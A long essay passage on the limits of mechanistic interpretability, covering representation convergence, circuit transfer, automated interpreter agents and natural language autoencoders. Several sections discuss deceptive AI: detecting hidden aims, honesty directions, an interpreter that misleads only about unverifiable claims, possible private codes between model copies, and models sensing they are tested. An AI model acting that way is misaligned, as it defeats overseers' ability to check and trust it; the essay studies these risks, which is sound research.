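An experiment on mice illustrates the last step. While a mouse waits to make a movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Either half could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone would not have shown. The same approach would reveal the two routes in the network that adds digits twice, since its answers are wrong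 only when both routes are off.

### Structure that nobody looked for

All these tests cover only the inputs and parts that researchers thought to examine. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that this makes full understanding unattainable. A person can't hold all the detail of a large AI in mind, and settling for the ability to answer any particular question about it, given plenty of time, doesn't avoid the problem. To be certain of one answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns it, which again requires accounting for all the detail.

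A more modest goal is to find good but imperfect arguments. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks that self-repair and heads that push against the right answer make it hard in practice. The commenter also doubted that such a modest goal still counts as "ambitious". The two sides may largely agree on what to do, since the commenter likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue.

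The objection is largely correct about guarantees. The claim that the toy networks add any three numbers is false because of *h*₃, and no number of tests on digits would reveal this. But ruling out hidden structure doesn't always require understanding it. Someone who reads the weights can see that *h*₃ stays at zero unless *a* exceeds 100, and can guarantee that the sum is correct below that point without knowing why *h*₃ exists. Compact proofs do the same by putting limits on the unexplained parts. For a large model, these limits would probably be far too loose to be useful, so the objection holds in practice for now, though nobody has proved that it must always hold.

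The objection matters less for monitoring, where a rough explanation may be enough. It matters most to anyone who hopes to certify that a model has no hidden aim, because the unexamined part is most likely to be important when the model is deceptive.

Gao agrees that the field is far from complete explanations. To test a feature's description, he would predict the feature's activations from the description alone, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and check whether the model still works as well. He would test circuits with causal scrubbing or a successor to it. On the strictest measures, every existing technique scores zero. His team's circuits passed only a weaker test, and neurons picked at random from the team's sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

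Current explanations may contain some truth even if they score zero on the strictest measures. But when two methods both score zero, those measures can't show which is closer to working, so researchers have to rely on weaker ones for now. Gao thinks the way researchers earn credit is an obstacle to tightening them. Repeating an old result under a stricter test gives better evidence of whether it is true, but the paper looks no more impressive than the original, so few people want to write it.

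## Does understanding one mind help with another?

An explanation that passes every test still describes only the network that researchers tested. AI companies release new models every few months, and if each one needs a fresh explanation, researchers will always be behind. A science of minds in general also needs findings about one mind to hold for others. Different minds could share concepts, procedures for doing a task, or the parts that carry out those procedures, and the evidence differs for each.

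### Do different networks sort things alike?

Two networks might share concepts because they learn about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different aims on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and both come from the same world, so a network that learns from enough of either should form much the same picture of it.

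Researchers can't test this by matching activations one by one, because two networks may have different numbers of neurons, and neuron 12 in one has no special connection to neuron 12 in the other. They compare what each network treats as similar. They give photographs to an image network and the matching captions to a language model, and for every item they list its *k* nearest neighbours, the items with the closest activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

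$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of items, and *N* is the list of an item's neighbours in network A or B. Suppose *k* is 2, and the image network puts a photograph of a beagle nearest to photographs of a wolf and a fox, while the language model puts the beagle's caption nearest to the captions for a wolf and a cat. The lists share one of their two neighbours, so the beagle scores 0.5.

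Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image networks, but the agreement was modest. The highest score was 0.16, which means that an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model and its ten nearest in the other had 1.6 in common on average. Two random lists of ten drawn from the 1,024 items would share about 0.1. They left open whether the remaining gap from full agreement was noise or a real difference.

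They gave three reasons to expect convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than one that does few. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions. They then worked out an idealised case, in which a learner treats two observations as similar if they occur together more often than chance would suggest:

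$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance. Their similarity is the natural log of this ratio, or about 3.9. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only text would both arrive at 3.9, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues mention that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture the experience of a total eclipse. But arranging colours by their statistics in text gave roughly the same result as using photographs, and both arrangements were close to how people perceive colours.

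### How much of the agreement is real?

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When networks are wide and examples are few, some measures show similarity even between unrelated sets of numbers. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

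They correct the score by shuffling the captions, so they no longer match the photographs, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. For example, if the raw score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among all items. The correlation between its scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things they place near each other, and named this weaker claim after Plato's pupil Aristotle.

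The shuffling partly answers a complaint in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, since agreement by chance should survive shuffling. But passing the test doesn't show that the networks share an accurate picture of reality, which is the more philosophical half of the complaint.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scale alone doesn't explain the difference Gröger's team found. The neighbour score depends only on *which* items are related, whereas CKA also depends on *how closely*. The paper therefore builds a fairer large-scale measure by joining all the items with the set of links that has the shortest total length, then counting the links that two networks have in common. This measure also showed convergence after correction. When the distances had to match as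 well, agreement weakened both among neighbours and across the whole collection.

The most damaging result is that image and language networks agree far less when the collection of items is larger. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so both networks pair it with some other vehicle. With millions of pictures, the image network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still agreed when the collection grew, so the larger test wasn't simply too hard. Recent, stronger language models also didn't continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

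Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Gröger's result also concerns a coarse grouping, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%. Someone using concepts from one kind of mind to read another could probably rely on "vehicle" but perhaps not on distinctions between kinds of vehicle. Many distinctions that matter for safety are fine ones, such as the difference between a mistake and a lie, and these studies didn't test them. Two language models trained on similar text are a more promising case.

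### Concepts that the world supplies

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes a more theoretical argument for shared concepts. In 2021 he described the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many different minds, including human ones, settle on roughly the same summaries of the world. He reasons that most details of a physical system make no difference far away, and that the few that do are worth remembering whatever the mind is built from. Ruthenis gives the pressure of a gas as an example of such a summary.

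Wentworth and David Lorell have since made part of the idea exact. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and two observers see 1,000 flips. Once someone knows which type of coin it is, the first 500 flips don't help them predict the last 500. Either half of the flips is also almost always enough to work out the type. Wentworth and Lorell call a summary that meets these two conditions a natural latent.

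In a 2025 paper they proved that natural latents translate between minds. In the main step, Alice has a concept that meets the first condition, so the two halves of the data are independent once its value is known. Bob has a concept that he can read off from either half. Given Alice's concept, the two halves are independent but always agree about Bob's, which is possible only if her concept determines his. If both people's concepts meet both conditions, each can be worked out from the other. The proof doesn't depend on neurons or layers, so it applies equally to a brain, a transformer and a design that nobody has built.

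The 2025 theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the data and to divide it up in the same way. It doesn't show that real minds use natural latents, or that the concepts people care about most are among them. "Type of coin" qualifies because every batch of flips contains evidence of it. It is much less clear whether "honest" or "harmful" qualifies. Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner reviewed the research programme in 2023 and found a wide gap between the theorems of that time and the broad hypothesis, which remains even though the 2025 theorem is cleaner.

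### Two ways to add

Two networks can share concepts but use them differently. The adding network described earlier places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the Clock method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They found that very similar networks sometimes learn a different method, which they call the Pizza.

A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. With 7 numbers on the circle, 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1, so the halfway point lies in the direction of 205.7 degrees. Doubling that gives 411.4, a full circle plus 51.4 degrees, which is the position of the right answer, 1. The trouble is that the halfway point lies inside the circle, and the further apart the inputs are, the closer it comes to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7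 meet exactly in the centre, and so do 2 and 8, though their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues' formulas for the score of a candidate answer *c* show this weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the inputs move apart. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network used several circles to compensate for inputs where the extra factor is small. It was right on 32.8% of sums with one circle and on 91.4% with three.

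The Clock method requires multiplication, which adjustable attention makes easy, while the Pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Changing a network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used both. A researcher who fully explained one network could therefore have been wrong about the next, even though both learned the same sums from the same examples.

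Other researchers dispute how different the methods are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) see both as versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number fits both clues. Each group of neurons provides a less exact clue that narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clocks, Pizzas and deeper networks. A later paper by many of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and argues that the two designs also use equivalent representations.

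If they are right, an explanation can transfer as long as it is abstract enough. But a more abstract explanation predicts less about any particular network. A person who knew only the shared strategy would expect a network to combine several rough clues, but wouldn't know that a network reduced to a single Pizza circle fails when the inputs are opposite each other. Adding the detail needed to predict that failure makes the explanation less likely to be true of the next network.

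### From one language model to the next

Language models show a similar pattern. Other researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for the "Mary" and "John" task, while the Pythia models, an open family built for research, share a different one across sizes. Sun and Toneva checked this with their test for shared explanations, where a score of 1 means the test can't distinguish two models' mechanisms. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. For this task, researchers could apparently learn how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights works by studying one with 160 million, but they would learn much less about GPT-2.

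A circuit may not even explain a model's behaviour across a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant explained the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs. Retraining can also change a circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that had all learned, with perfect accuracy, to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

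The structures that survive retraining tend to be larger than a single part. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of four small language models that differed only in their random start, but it doesn't explain their differences in detail. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), two training runs learn the same features, but one set is rotated relative to the other, like two copies of a map with north at different edges. If so, tools that read activations should transfer once the rotation is known, while tools tied to particular weights should transfer less well. The evidence comes from models with at most 70 million weights.

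For most published circuits, nobody knows whether the same circuit exists in other models. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually can't say whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, or even in the same model trained from another random start. Hu and colleagues think researchers should routinely ask what stays the same across such changes, because the answer indicates the level at which to describe the mechanism.

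### Brains and image networks

Two language models are similar to each other, but brains differ greatly from today's AI. They are the only available minds that do, which makes them the hardest test of transfer currently possible. The first results were encouraging. In the 1950s and 60s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles. Image networks develop similar edge detectors in their early layers without anyone designing them in. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that a network trained to recognise objects, but not to imitate the brain, could also predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to new pictures. Its last layer accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the highest visual area.

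Researchers get such a figure by finding the weighted sum of the network's activations that best matches a neuron's responses to one set of pictures, then testing the same sum on others. If brains and networks are converging on one representation of reality, better networks should match brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses this prediction to test the Platonic hypothesis on language models.

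Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that good predictions of this kind are weak evidence about mechanism. In ordinary photographs, things shaped like an elephant also have an elephant's skin, so a network that relies on skin texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. When experimenters put an elephant's skin on a picture of a cat, people tend to see a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues wanted more experiments like this, which change one property at a time, and fewer contests to predict the most data.

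Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating theories about the brain, and that a bad theory is no reason to give up the language. Researchers can train a network on different pictures or with a different objective and test it again. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but in making it Golan and colleagues concede that the networks Bowers criticised work differently from people in ways the prediction scores did not reveal. The scores also have the weaknesses that Gröger and colleagues describe, since the choice of measure can change which network looks most like a brain.

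### A worm and a fly

Neuroscientists have the complete wiring of some small brains, which is the nearest thing in biology to having an artificial neural network's weights. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986. People have wondered ever since why the map doesn't explain the worm's behavior.

In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well a worm's wiring predicts the signals between its neurons. They used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to. In mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, some of the unexpected responses disappeared.

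The fruit fly gives more reason for hope. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of the wiring in an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a very simple simulation. Every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total is high enough. The strength of a connection depends on how many contact points the map shows, and the chemical that a neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits its targets. When the team switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation identified neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of these predictions. The simulation also reproduced a circuit for cleaning the antennae. Feeding and grooming involve fairly short paths from sense organs to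 muscles, so this doesn't show that wiring would explain how a fly learns or chooses.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) used simulated networks to study when wiring is enough to predict a network's activity. Two networks with identical connections could do the same task with quite different internal activity if their individual neurons had different properties. Recording a small share of the neurons was often enough to determine what the rest were doing, so biologists may be able to learn a lot from a wiring map and a modest number of recordings.

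Unlike worm researchers, AI researchers can read every signal in the trained network they study. But the neurons in two separately trained networks don't match up the way the neurons in two worms do. Genes build the same 302 named neurons in nearly every worm of the common sex, so a finding about a neuron in one worm also applies to its counterpart in another.

Mouse brains don't match cell by cell either, and prediction has transferred between them better than explanation has. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. With a little extra data from a new mouse, the network could predict how that mouse's neurons would respond, even to kinds of video it had not been trained on. But the predictor is itself a large neural network that would need explaining. A person can use it to forecast what a mouse's neurons will do without learning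 how the mouse sees, much as the microprocessor study found patterns in a chip without finding out how it worked.

### Designs unlike today's

Nearly all the evidence about AI comes from a narrow range of systems. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that research and commercial interests determine which models exist, so existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models look alike even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their hypothesis to systems trained to do well at many tasks, since a specialised system might do better with shortcuts that don't reflect reality.

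A future AI might have no attention heads, keep learning while it works, and acquire most of its knowledge from simulations instead of human writing. The circuits that researchers found in GPT-2 would have no obvious counterpart in it. A tool that identifies a model's concepts from the words it is likely to output would fail if the model had no vocabulary. Researchers would need a way to find the new system's parts without knowing its design in advance, and to recognise concepts that no person has. They would also need to know which regularities of training still held.

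Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to minds of any design, but only where they make the same predictions. An AI much more capable than people will predict some things that people can't, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the concepts the AI uses for those predictions translate into human ones. This fits the alarmist expectation that methods will fail on the systems where failure is most dangerous. Soares makes the same point about theories with his comparison to Newton's mechanics.

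The prospect of unfamiliar designs is one reason Gao, the OpenAI researcher, favors pursuing full understanding, which he expects to apply more widely than a fix that nobody understands. Simon and colleagues similarly think their theory of training might help explain biological intelligence. They compare it to aerodynamics, which was developed for aircraft and then helped explain how birds fly. They also want the theory's limits to be explicit. Aerodynamics could cover birds because birds and aircraft move through the same air, but researchers don't yet know what comparable feature, if any, all minds share.

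## Can a person hold the explanation?

An explanation could be true, pass every test and apply to many networks, and still be too long for anyone to follow. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think this is the basic flaw in mechanistic interpretability. Their 2025 essay in AI Frontiers is informal, but the argument comes down to five premises:

1. Capable AI models are complex systems. They have countless weak connections among huge numbers of parts, and they behave in ways that a few of those parts would not.
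2. A model's abilities are in its weights, which take up terabytes in today's most advanced models.
3. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, ideally using only short-term memory.
4. An explanation that short leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule covers.
5. Safety depends on the rare cases, because they are often where the risks arise.

If all five are true, any explanation a person could hold would omit what safety researchers most need to know.

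### Weather, parking spaces and exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. People also can't explain many of their own decisions. A driver who chooses one of two adjacent parking spaces often can't say why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this tacit knowledge in the phrase "we know more than we can tell". Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of an AI's reasoning when people can't give one of their own reasoning.

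Neither analogy is decisive. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because temperature and pressure summarise them well, but they still explain storms by the physics of moving air. The weather is therefore a reason to look for good summaries rather than give up on mechanisms. The driver's example shows the limits of introspection, but someone with a complete record of the driver's brain might work out what the driver can't report.

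A better argument is that if a paragraph could capture everything a model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. This is a strong argument against a short summary of a whole model, but a much weaker one against a short explanation of a single decision, such as why a model mistook a particular lamp post for a pedestrian.

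They also have evidence that short descriptions miss exceptions. In 2021 researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a clear pattern. The pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to carry out one task. Those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format.

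### A terabyte and a question

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of a model with a terabyte of weights into less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. A kilobyte of English text takes about 40 seconds to read. At six bytes a word, a terabyte (10¹² bytes) would hold about 167 billion words, and someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,270 years to finish it.

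A person can answer one question about a model's weights without memorizing them all. A web browser has millions of lines of code, and probably no one has read them all. A programmer who wants to know why pages print badly finds the code for printing, reads a few hundred lines, and assumes the rest works as described. Similarly, biologists can explain how a muscle cell contracts without discussing how it copies its DNA.

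If people can understand a model in this way, the premise about length fails, because each answer has to fit in someone's head but the whole collection doesn't. The premise about rare cases also weakens, since a large reference work can record exceptions that a summary would drop, as medical textbooks do with diseases that most doctors will never see.

Dividing an explanation into parts helps only if people can study the parts separately. Programmers divide software into such parts on purpose. Cells are less neatly divided, and a drug that targets one protein often affects others, which is one reason companies still have to test drugs on people. Trained networks are more like cells, since one weight can belong to many circuits.

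Whether a person can hold the explanation also depends on the question. "Why did the model refuse this request?" is about one event, and a short answer might be enough. "Would the model ever sabotage its user's work?" is about every situation the model could meet, so the answer could be wrong if people have missed any hidden structure. If people could explain 99.99% of a model's conversations, 100,000 in every billion would remain unexplained, and a dangerous habit might appear only in those. The argument from size is therefore weak against explaining particular behaviours, but much stronger against certifying a whole model.

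### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons. In a simple version, researchers record a model's activations on two sets of prompts, for example while it answers honestly and while it lies. They average each set and subtract one from the other:

$$d = \text{average}(h_{\text{honest}}) - \text{average}(h_{\text{dishonest}})$$

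Researchers can use the resulting direction, *d*, to monitor or change the model. Suppose the honest average is (3, 1) and the dishonest average is (1, 1), so *d* is (2, 0). Along this direction, a new activation of (1.5, 4) is closer to the dishonest average. Adding half of *d* gives (2.5, 4), which is closer to the honest one. Researchers can do this without knowing which circuit produced the activation or which later parts of the model use it.

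Hendrycks and Hiscott say their side has used such methods to reduce models' knowledge of dangerous subjects, among other things, though they are describing their own work. They also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which they think suggests that overall organisation matters more than any single component.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about rare cases also applies here. An average over many examples of lying is a very short description of lying and could easily miss an unusual kind. They can reply that they measure safety and don't claim to explain the model, but the measurements cover only the cases somebody tested.

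### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

People may also be able to learn things from a machine that nobody has put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They searched its activations for directions that corresponded to plans lasting several moves. They kept only the concepts that another AI could learn and that contained information missing from AlphaZero's representation of human games.

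Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts each, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
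|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position. It then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. Another concept involved playing for space despite having fewer pieces or pawns. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in another afterwards.

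The evidence is encouraging but thin. The smallest gain was a single puzzle, no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The pupils were also among the best players in the world. Still, the study suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows from examples, much as they acquire other tacit knowledge. But the grandmasters learned to choose some of AlphaZero's moves without learning how its network finds them.

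### Giving the job to AI

An AI might be able to produce and keep track of an explanation that is too long for people. Automated interpretability began with simple jobs, such as naming SAE features, but newer systems run their own experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines each part of a circuit in turn. It observes the part's activity, guesses what the part does, and writes code to test the guess by changing activations. If the guess fails, it tries again, up to three times.

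Researchers tested the system on 84 small transformers derived from simple programs, so they already knew what each part did. They also tested it on ten parts of Llama 3 8B that are, or had appeared to be, involved in adding three numbers. The results depended on which language model ran the system.

| Language model | Roles of parts identified | Tasks identified | Llama parts explained correctly |
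|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |

There were only five possible roles, and always choosing the most common one would have scored 44%. Gemini did best at identifying the tasks of the small networks and worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that only accompanied the right answer for causes of it. A good score on networks with known answers was therefore a poor predictor of performance on a real one.

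Correct answers can also come without proper evidence. Khan and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 work on 31 of the small networks without prescribed steps. It identified as many tasks as the structured system did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the network.

Published circuits don't provide a clean test either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran a similar system on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and compared its explanations of six circuits with those of human experts. The system seemed competitive, though its explanations usually didn't match the experts' perfectly. But the researchers found signs that Opus had memorised at least one of the published answers, and some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. One attention head supposedly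 attended to the previous word or part of a word, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to that position only 42% of the time.

### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic has tried to skip the circuits and translate activations directly into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, *V*, learns to describe a list of activations *h* in words. The second, *R*, sees only the description and has to recover the activations. Training reduces the average error

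$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy should do badly. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The tool has been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

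Nothing in the formula requires the descriptions to be true, however. They contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. The general themes were more reliable than the details, so the researchers trust a claim more if it recurs across neighbouring words. They can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can only test claims about the model's beliefs indirectly. For example, when they made a safety test more realistic, the descriptions referred less often to being tested, as would be expected if they reflected the model's suspicions.

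Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but that doing so throughout training made them vague. They also found that long training could make the tool worse at bringing out some kinds of information, even while the reconstructions kept improving. A description can help rebuild the activations simply by repeating the text, which gives an auditor no new information.

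A stricter test of such tools is whether they help anyone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI predictor read a conversation with a model and judge whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B got the range of a random-number function wrong in 26 of 30 attempts when the code called the inputs "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

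Access to natural language autoencoders, SAEs or a third tool that answers questions about activations did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools had helped in earlier exercises, where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular quirk. Here, the descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant words and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This result fits the title of a critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). White-box understanding requires predictions about new situations, and the tools did not improve those predictions on this test.

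### Who checks the interpreter?

An AI that explains another AI is itself a network that nobody fully understands. The problem is worse when the interpreter starts as a copy of the model it examines, because it might share any tendency to deceive. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers can test an interpreter without understanding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the two copies might develop a private code that people reading the descriptions would miss, so they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the plain meaning. In another test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse,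 converted it back into activations and applied the difference to the model, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

Such checks make honest mistakes easier to catch, but they work less well against an interpreter that is truthful about the claims people can verify and misleads them only about the rest.

### An explanation that no one can follow

Suppose an AI wrote ten million pages about how another model works, and its predictions about that model kept coming true. If people could ask about any behaviour, follow the answer and test it, they would be in much the same position as the browser's programmers, and we could reasonably say they had white-box understanding. If they could follow none of the explanation, they would have accurate predictions but no understanding of the model, even if the AI understood it.

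People can sometimes trust reasoning they can't follow in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof had too many cases to check comfortably by hand. Mathematicians later rewrote it so that a simple, well-tested program could verify every step, and people can understand why that program is reliable.

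People could come to trust an AI's account of another model in the same way if its claims were exact enough for a simple program to check. Researchers have checked such claims this way for tiny networks that pick the largest of four numbers. A program can't yet check the claim that a model has no plan to deceive anyone, so anyone who accepts that claim from an AI interpreter has to take the interpreter's word for it.

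## Will understanding come in time?

An explanation that people can check helps with safety only if they have it before AI becomes dangerous. Nate Soares agrees that artificial networks are easier to study than brains, but he expects understanding to come too late. He thinks so partly because of the order in which people make discoveries and partly because new theories tend to fail when conditions change.

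### Which discoveries come first

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares predicts that as people learn how networks work, they will find out how to make AI more capable before they find out how to align it. He expects that anyone who could read a trained network would find duplicated work and steps that interfere with one another. Engineers could remove this waste without knowing the AI's aims. To align it, they would have to identify those aims and predict whether they would change as the AI grew more capable. Soares concludes that alignment will always lag behind unless people stop working on capabilities just as that work becomes easier and cheaper.

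A few published cases fit his prediction. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Once "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, they help the model continue "Harry" with "Potter". Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, who were looking for an alternative to attention that needed less computation, built a small test of this ability. Existing alternatives did badly on it, so the team designed a new one, H3, that passed. A related design, Hyena, matched a transformer's performance with about 20% less training computation. Mamba, which simplified H3's layout, is now a component of several commercial models.

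In another case, from 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues noticed that language models give a lot of attention to the first few words of a text, even unimportant ones. When programs dropped those words to save memory, the models broke down. Keeping just four of them let the models continue writing fluently through millions of words.

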